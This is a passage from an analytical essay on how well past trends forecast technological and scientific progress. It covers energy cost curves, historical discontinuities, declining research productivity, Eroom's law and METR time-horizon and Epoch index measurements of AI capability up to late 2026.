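A smaller difference between the studies is that Nagy and colleagues forecast costs from fitted lines. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, the last year in their data, so their solar forecast drops sharply in its first year to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest cost gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

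### Extrapolation against expert judgement

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared both laws with expert judgement on six energy technologies whose costs experts had already forecast. They generated statistical forecasts from various past years, using either time or cumulative deployment, and compared the expert and statistical forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

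The statistical forecasts had middle estimates closer to the 2019 costs, and their ranges were more likely to include those costs. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, such as widespread policies to support clean energy. The six results are also a small sample, and they are not independent, because one policy can lower the costs of several technologies at once. The authors acknowledge this in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the climate research centre CMCC.

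The experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that past expert forecasts were often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the range too often. Statistical forecasts have the advantage that their error bars are based on past forecast errors. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond projected a continued fall of about 10% a year but gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the autocorrelation term, their formula would put that chance at about 1%.

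Official forecasters were far more cautious about solar power, and Scott Alexander criticised them for repeatedly predicting a levelling-off. Way and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the standard energy models systematically underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. The energy researcher Gambhir suggested a social reason in an interview with Quartz, saying that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast before.

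Extrapolation can also overestimate growth. In 2014 the International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels producing 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. Farmer and Lafond pointed out that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and that, if this continued, it would supply 20% of the world's total energy by 2027. In the mid-2020s it was still far short of that share. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, so their successful cost forecasts do not justify extrapolating every exponential trend in the industry.

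### Sudden jumps

A trend that holds on average could still be useless to a forecaster if most of the progress came in rare leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched for such leaps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would normally have taken 100 years but took only five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

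AI Impacts counted every discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. It found 88 discontinuities, in 20 of the 38 trends, but judged only 20 of the 88 robust. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. On average, the trends had about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, and these contributed 14% of total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

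The jumps were concentrated in certain kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Trends studied | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

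Product features may jump most often because one determined person can sometimes set a record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the SS Great Eastern, an 1858 ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. As far as she can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a bigger ship for four decades. Measures of how well something does its job are harder to push up, because the improvement has to be useful.

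Nuclear weapons were an important departure from the past trend in explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a new source of energy, fission, and the Manhattan Project spent around $23 billion in today's money developing the bomb. Extrapolating from the history of chemical explosives would have given no warning of this jump, although a physicist who understood fission might have anticipated it.

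A measure can also jump while the technology behind it improves gradually. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 with the first non-stop flight, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not count towards this record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. This makes it hard to extrapolate results on a test that only complete success can pass, because years of unmeasured progress may show up all at once.

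Measuring jumps in years of progress has weaknesses too, because the result depends on the trend chosen. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier growth of warships better. Counting in years also makes jumps look rare in fast-moving fields. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement at once. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. This is only weak evidence that progress in AI is smooth, because a two-year jump would also matter to a forecaster.

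Some leaps also changed the rate of progress afterwards. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of a new compound in 1987. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, but rose by 129 each year after a single flight in 1956. A forecaster who added such a leap to the old trend would have underestimated later records by a growing margin.

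### Why technologies keep different rates

If each technology tends to keep its own rate of progress, something lasting about the technology probably sets that rate. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, suggest two such features. They model inventors as combining existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. A technology whose parts interact closely benefits from that stock more slowly, because improving one part causes trouble in others. A chip that processes information is easier to divide into independent parts than an engine that transmits power. The other feature is how much performance improves when designers change a dimension, such as making a transistor smaller.

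Christopher Magee's group at MIT has also tried to estimate rates of improvement for technologies whose performance nobody has tracked. Singh and colleagues sorted about five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 technological domains. They measured how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations. A patent is central if many of the paths linking earlier inventions to later ones pass through it. Centrality scores run from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5.

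Among 30 technologies with measured rates, average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. Leaving out a small statistical correction, the fitted equation is

yearly rate = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is the average centrality of the domain's patents. An X of 0.25 gives about 3% a year, 0.5 gives 15%, and 0.75 gives 73%. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents improve faster because they gain more from advances elsewhere.

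Their estimates range from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. I would not put much weight on the highest estimates. The measured rates that Basnet and Magee report for technologies of this kind run only from 3% to 65%, so the equation extrapolates far beyond its data. Most of the fastest domains are also in software, where performance records are rare. The 0.8 correlation comes from comparing different technologies, so it does not establish that a rise in a field's centrality would come before a rise in its rate, which someone would need to know to predict a trend break.

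Singh and colleagues also argue that S-curves tend to describe single components, single companies or short periods, while the best performance across a whole technology keeps rising exponentially. In one case they cite, the performance of the equipment that aligns patterns on chips levelled off only temporarily. But Gambhir (2021) warns that material shortages and fundamental limits on efficiency could stop costs from falling as they have in the past.

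### From technologies to research fields

All of these datasets favour technologies that stayed in production. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which an abandoned technology is unlikely to have. Farmer and Lafond also used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Among the 13 they excluded was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Their results therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, and much less about whether a promising young field will keep improving. AI Impacts' sample is biased in the other direction, towards dramatic leaps.

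Cost is also an unusually convenient measure because the unit being priced can stay the same over time. A kilowatt-hour in 1980 is the same as one today, although other products, such as televisions, have improved greatly. Research fields have no such fixed unit, so when AI researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one, part of the apparent change in the rate of progress comes from the new test. This adds errors that Farmer and Lafond's formula leaves out.

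Still, the formula helps judge how far ahead one can forecast from a short record. Suppose that AI capabilities behaved like these costs and that the current trend began in 2019, which gives seven years of data. Even without autocorrelation, the variance of a forecast 14 years ahead would be about 16 times that of a forecast two years ahead. A forecaster could have good reason to trust the trend until 2028 but very little reason to trust it until 2040.

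## Research output per researcher in other sciences

Farmer and Lafond's cost records show how fast each technology improved but not how much research that took, and the research model requires both. Bloom and colleagues collected both kinds of data for computer chips, crops, medicine and American companies. Their work is the main evidence that research productivity falls as a field advances.

### Measuring research productivity

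Bloom and colleagues divide a field's growth by its research effort:

research productivity = yearly growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

Output is whatever the field is trying to raise, such as bushels of corn per acre. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of male college graduates. A field that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on people or microscopes.

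The ratio would stay constant if a fixed number of researchers could keep a field growing by the same percentage every year. Many models of economic growth assume this, which amounts to setting β to zero in the idea production function.

Chips are the clearest case against the assumption that output per researcher stays constant. From 1971 to 2014, chip density grew by a steady 35% a year while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If the researchers of 2014 had been as productive as those of 1971, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold, and density would have doubled about every 40 days.

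If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, chip density would have been growing by under 9% a year in 2014, doubling every eight years. This estimate uses the formula for a field with constant effort and Jones's β of 0.2 for chips. Chips would have become roughly a thousand times as dense between 1971 and 2014, rather than about three million times. On this model, nearly all of the steady trend after the first few years depended on hiring more researchers.

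The figure of 18 depends on which companies' research spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues get 8 if they weight each company's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 with a broader count. Counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* doubts that percentage growth is the right measure. Once chips were some 32 million times as dense as in 1970, the next doubling added 32 million times as many transistors as the first had, so the commentator finds it unsurprising that it took more people. Measured by transistors added, each effective researcher in 2014 achieved more than 150,000 times as much as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is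 getting harder to achieve. Percentage growth is still the right measure for forecasting doubling times, though, because anyone who extrapolates Moore's law needs to know how much research each further doubling will take.

### Crops, medicine and companies

The other cases mostly point the same way, but the sizes vary a great deal.

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
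|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | 21 |
| Cotton yields, seed and crop-protection research | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold | does not halve |
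| Breast cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | 11 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | 7 |
| Listed companies' sales | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | 6 |

Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Growth in corn yields slowed by more than half, so corn's research productivity fell by more than its research effort rose. Cotton research became more productive if research on pesticides and herbicides counts as effort, which is an exception to the claim in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that research productivity is falling everywhere.

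Medicine needed a different measure of output, since American life expectancy has risen in a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by progress against a disease as

share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort on each disease by the number of publications or clinical trials, because it lacked good data on spending by disease. This is a weak substitute, because researchers may have begun to publish more papers for the same amount of work. For all cancers together, productivity fell only 1.2-fold when effort was measured by publications but 4.8-fold when it was measured by trials.

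Cancer research productivity also changed direction, rising from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then falling. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but only just over one in 2006. A forecaster in 1985 would have had ten years of data showing that cancer research was becoming more productive.

The evidence from companies covers more of the economy but is less precise. Bloom and colleagues infer new ideas from growth in sales, employment or stock-market value, all of which can change for other reasons. Among the 469 companies with sales data for three decades, research productivity rose at 12% and stayed roughly constant at only about 4%. They left out decades in which a company's sales shrank, which could have biased the sample, but research productivity still fell about eightfold when they included those companies and set their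 growth to 1%.

Most of these declines come from the rise in effort. In the US economy, research productivity fell 41-fold. Growth in research spending accounts for a factor of 23, and slower economic growth for less than a factor of two. Anything that increases spending without adding to progress will therefore look like a fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention the possibility that established companies now spend more on research to defend their market position. The same pattern would appear if progress depended on time and hardly at all on effort. Erdil and colleagues found that data from a single field are often not enough to rule this out.

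### Harder ideas or harder growth

Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas have become harder to find, mainly by comparing growth with research spending. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to count the ideas themselves in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They matched US patents to Census Bureau records covering private employers of every size, then studied separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

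Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level by the 2010s among all firms, but ended lower than they began among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied. This may be partly because innovation has moved elsewhere, as listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55% and manufacturers' share from over 70% to about 30%.

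Fort and colleagues also estimated that a 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the mid-2010s. This is a correlation and may reflect good years that raised both spending and patenting. But good years could explain the rise from 2.5% to 4.6% only if they had become steadily more important.

They adjust spending for inflation using consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than graduates' pay. Adjusting by pay instead would make research effort grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort rise even faster, so the choice of adjustment does not explain their disagreement with Bloom and colleagues.

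A bigger difficulty is that the amount of progress a patent represents can change, since patent offices can become more lenient and firms can patent smaller advances. Fort and colleagues therefore use two measures of quality, citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both rose per dollar over the whole period. However, breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, collapsed and then began to recover, so a forecast made at the peak of the surge would have been badly wrong.

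Their own results also give some support to Bloom and colleagues. They estimated how average patenting changed over time for a given level of effort, in 18 versions with different measures of patents and effort. Only two showed a clear long-run decline, but one of those compared ordinary patents with research spending, which is the most direct comparison.

Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was stronger in the 2010s than in the late 1970s. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, size and age, declined from the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large companies have become better at excluding rivals. Comparing firms could also overstate how much patents benefit the economy as a whole, because some of what a patenting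 firm gains may come at its competitors' expense.

The two papers can both be right about their own measures. Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year in an economy growing by 2%, and later 300 researchers produce 300 patents a year while growth is still 2%. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but growth per researcher has fallen by two-thirds. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so by their definition ideas have become harder to find. Fort and colleagues count patents and look for another cause of the fall in growth per researcher. On either account, past growth required a rising research budget, so the practical advice for someone extrapolating economic growth is the same.

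The disagreement matters more for predicting the effects of AI. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if ideas have become harder to find, the answer is more and better researchers. AI could supply them. If the obstacle lies between ideas and growth, AI could multiply ideas but do much less for the economy. In that case, forecasts of progress in a laboratory science would be more reliable than forecasts of its economic benefits.

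### A sixty-year trend that broke

Drug development had one of the longest declines in research productivity on record. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

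Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of drug research from 1970 onward, using approvals of new drugs and the research spending of the main American industry association's members. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 were only fivefold below their 1970 level. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, they would have been about 17-fold below it. Extrapolating the 1970–2007 trend would therefore have underestimated productivity in 2014 by a factor of about 3.5.

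Ending in 2014 exaggerates the recovery somewhat, because that was one of the best years for approvals on record. But Scannell also co-wrote *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 article that dated the turn to around 2010. He and his coauthors attributed much of the recovery to better information for choosing which drugs to pursue, such as genetic evidence that a particular protein causes a disease.

Even a more cautious method, Lindy's law, would have given a sixty-year-old trend an 86% chance of lasting another ten years. A forecaster who followed the growth of genetics might have done better, but genetics had also been advancing for years while approvals per dollar kept falling.

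Approvals per dollar may also have improved more than medicine did. A treatment for a rare disease and a treatment for heart disease each count as one approval, so a company can raise the count by choosing diseases with smaller, cheaper trials. Patients with those diseases benefit, but the count no longer measures what it did in 1980.

### Measuring science by prizes and citations

Much of basic science has no measure of output comparable to bushels per acre. *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 *Atlantic* article by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen, relied on scientists' judgments instead. Researchers at leading universities compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and chose the more important one. Physicists tended to rate discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s above later ones. Chemists and medical scientists rated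 discoveries made after the Second World War slightly above earlier ones. Since the number of scientists and their budgets had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each unit of effort was producing less.

Their survey can't easily show how much less. The Nobel committees honour only a few discoveries a year in each field, however many good ones there are, so a science that made ten times as many major discoveries might score the same. Older discoveries have also had more time for their importance to become clear. The survey supports the view that the best discoveries have not become much better, but it provides little evidence about the total number of discoveries.

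Other researchers have used citations, which exist for millions of papers. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) uses an index that compares how later researchers cite a paper with how they cite its sources. The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and R the number that cite only its sources. It runs from −1 for a paper that builds on its predecessors to 1 for one that replaces them.

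Across 45 million papers, the average disruption score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and in the physical sciences it reached roughly zero. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from year to year, while the number of other papers grew vastly. This resembles the chip record, in which a growing effort produced a steady flow of results.

In 2024, Holst and colleagues attributed the fall largely to gaps in the data. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, B and R are zero, and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. These gaps are most common among older papers, so the average starts too high and falls as record-keeping improves. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remained when they removed papers without recorded references, and even when they used their critics' regression. They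 also said the critics' database contained nearly three times as many of these papers as theirs did.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, raised a different problem. Reference lists have become longer, so researchers cite old work more often, which raises R. A paper with F = 10, B = 5 and R = 85 scores 0.05. If longer lists double R, its score falls to 0.027, even though researchers' opinion of the paper hasn't changed. Park and colleagues had tried to allow for this by comparing real citations with randomly reshuffled ones, and found that the real scores fell further than the reshuffled ones.

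The reply gives some reason to believe that disruptiveness did decline, but the dispute leaves the size of the decline very uncertain, and with tens of millions of papers even a tiny decline can be statistically significant. In several fields, the index is also already so close to zero that extrapolating the old trend would have no clear meaning.

Citations are more useful for studying which papers get attention within a field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. New papers were less likely to join that list, and those that did rarely got there by gradually gaining attention. Chu and Evans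 suggest that researchers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known ones.

If so, λ in the research model could fall as a field grows, because each extra researcher adds papers that others can't keep up with. A forecaster who estimated λ while a field was small would then expect too much progress from its growth. But a field can progress quickly even if its most famous papers stay the same. Researchers may keep citing a standard method while rapidly improving what they do with it, and chip density kept doubling as the industry added researchers.

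### Which records can support a forecast

The most reliable records of progress use a fixed unit, such as the price of a kilowatt-hour, transistors per chip or bushels per acre. Death rates are nearly as reliable, although earlier diagnosis can make cancer survival look better without anyone living longer. A forecaster can extrapolate these records if she also forecasts the research effort behind them.

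Research productivity is much less precise because any uncertainty about effort carries over to it. In the research model, if a field's effort stops growing, the number of years its growth takes to halve is one divided by the yearly decline in research productivity. For chips, the narrow and broad counts of spending give declines of 4.8% and 7.6%, so growth would halve in about 21 or 13 years, which is a usable range. For cotton, counting only seed research gives 29 years, while adding crop protection gives no slowdown.

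Drug approvals and patents are useful for detecting a change that has already happened, but they can also shift because companies choose to develop or protect different things, even when the underlying science has not changed. Citation indices are weaker evidence because they depend directly on authors' habits and the completeness of databases. A long, smooth trend in any of these measures therefore does not by itself justify extrapolating it. Eroom's law was based on sixty years of data, but forecasters who relied on it in 2007 were wrong within seven years.

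## Trends in AI capabilities and how long they held

AI capability has no fixed unit like the bushel or the transistor, so METR's time horizons measure it by how long humans take to do the tasks that AI can complete. On this measure, AI capability stayed close to a single exponential trend from 2019 until early 2025, then rose well above it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

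Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

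Here t is the length of the task and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. A model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This spread is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

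METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On this line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model works unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a horizon measured against maintainers would be much shorter.

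### How the doubling time changed

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks made recent progress look faster.

| Estimate | Doubling time since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, revised to include o3 | 207 days | – | – |
| Old tasks, models to late 2025 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
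| New tasks, models to late 2025 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| New tasks, models to April 2026 | 188 days | 129 days | – |

The last row comes from METR's results file, as Poleg reports it. A doubling time of 207 days means growth of about 3.4-fold a year, 131 days means about 7-fold, and 89 days means about 17-fold.

Doubling times are shorter partly because time horizons grew faster after 2023, on both the old and new tasks. The change of tasks also made the trend steeper, because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

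Early 2025 is a good starting date for a hindcast. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, with a horizon of about an hour. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The table shows the horizon each doubling time would have forecast for that month, and when a model would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, if growth continued from Opus 4.6 at that rate.

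| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | One-month horizon, counting from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | April 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours | June 2027 |
| 89 days | 15 hours | January 2027 |

Extending the seven-month trend would have put a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, about 13 months later than it was reached. The error does not depend on one model. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, whereas a seven-month doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth.

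Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was well above the long-run line and that the 2024–2025 trend, if it continued, would lead to a one-month time horizon in 2027 instead of 2029. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs had improved as they used more years of past data, but someone forecasting AI time horizons would have done better to use only the most recent year or two.

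### Where the measurements run out

METR also measures long horizons least well. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had inflated them. Its fitting procedure included a small penalty on steep curves, which made every model's curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

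The same note reports that leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowers Opus 4.6's figure from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell to nine hours, even though this gave it a better record than it had earned. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

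Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the 3.2 hours that the seven-month trend implied. Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves, because a task that is easier for AI than its length suggests raises every model's horizon together. In a late November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

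METR considers its time-horizon estimates unreliable above about 16 hours. None of its roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its estimates of the longest tasks are also probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning about values above 16 hours since 8 May 2026, the day METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had guessed from Anthropic's benchmark results that Mythos would have a horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in the set.

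Benchmark saturation, when models become too capable for a test to measure further progress, is a problem for forecasters because it happens sooner in faster-moving fields. METR doubled the number of long tasks in its test set in January 2026, but within a few months the best models were too capable for the expanded set to measure well.

On 20 November 2026, METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than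 at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the speed-up of 2024

A trend in one set of software tasks could be specific to those tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps check this because it combines 37 benchmarks, including many in mathematics. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. A model earns a high score by doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly.

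The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 but could have picked another number, so models can be compared by the difference in their scores but not by percentage. Steady progress on the ECI therefore means a constant number of points per year, which seems to correspond to exponential growth in time horizons.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. The faster rate has lasted, since Epoch AI gave 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, and 167 to GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian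 news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

So two measures built in different ways both sped up in about 2024 and stayed faster, which makes this a trend break.

Part of the speed-up in time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, so models crossed much of this easier range just as the trend appeared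 to accelerate.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, time horizons rose from one hour to 12, doubling about every 97 days. This growth was entirely outside the flat region, so the flat region can't explain it. The ECI, which does not use human completion times, also sped up.

### New method or new trend

The most likely cause is the introduction of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch first estimated that the break came five months earlier, but with so few frontier models in 2024, that estimate could easily be off by several months. Epoch's later figure of 14 points a year starts in late 2024, which fits this explanation better.

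If a new method caused the speed-up, a forecaster needs to know how long its quick gains will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues that the fast pace is probably temporary. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. At first this training used a small share of their computing power. Training that starts at 1% of the computing budget can grow a hundredfold without the budget growing, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

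Neither the ECI nor METR's coding tasks showed much sign of a slowdown by late 2026. Progress could still slow in 2027, in which case the author might have been right about the cause but a year off on the date. Even then, the slower growth would start from a higher level, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves time horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. As with Farmer and Lafond's technology costs, that is a reason to extrapolate from the latest value.

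Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the AECI, the company's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### The S-curve forecast of early 2026

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made the best-known attempt to forecast a plateau from METR's data. They fitted two kinds of curve to the results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

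The simpler one was a single logistic curve, or S-curve. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at that point. Models released around then had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes, so the curve implied that horizons would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues' preferred model multiplied two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. In this model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over when the last one flattens, and then level off once there are no new technologies. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then plateaued.

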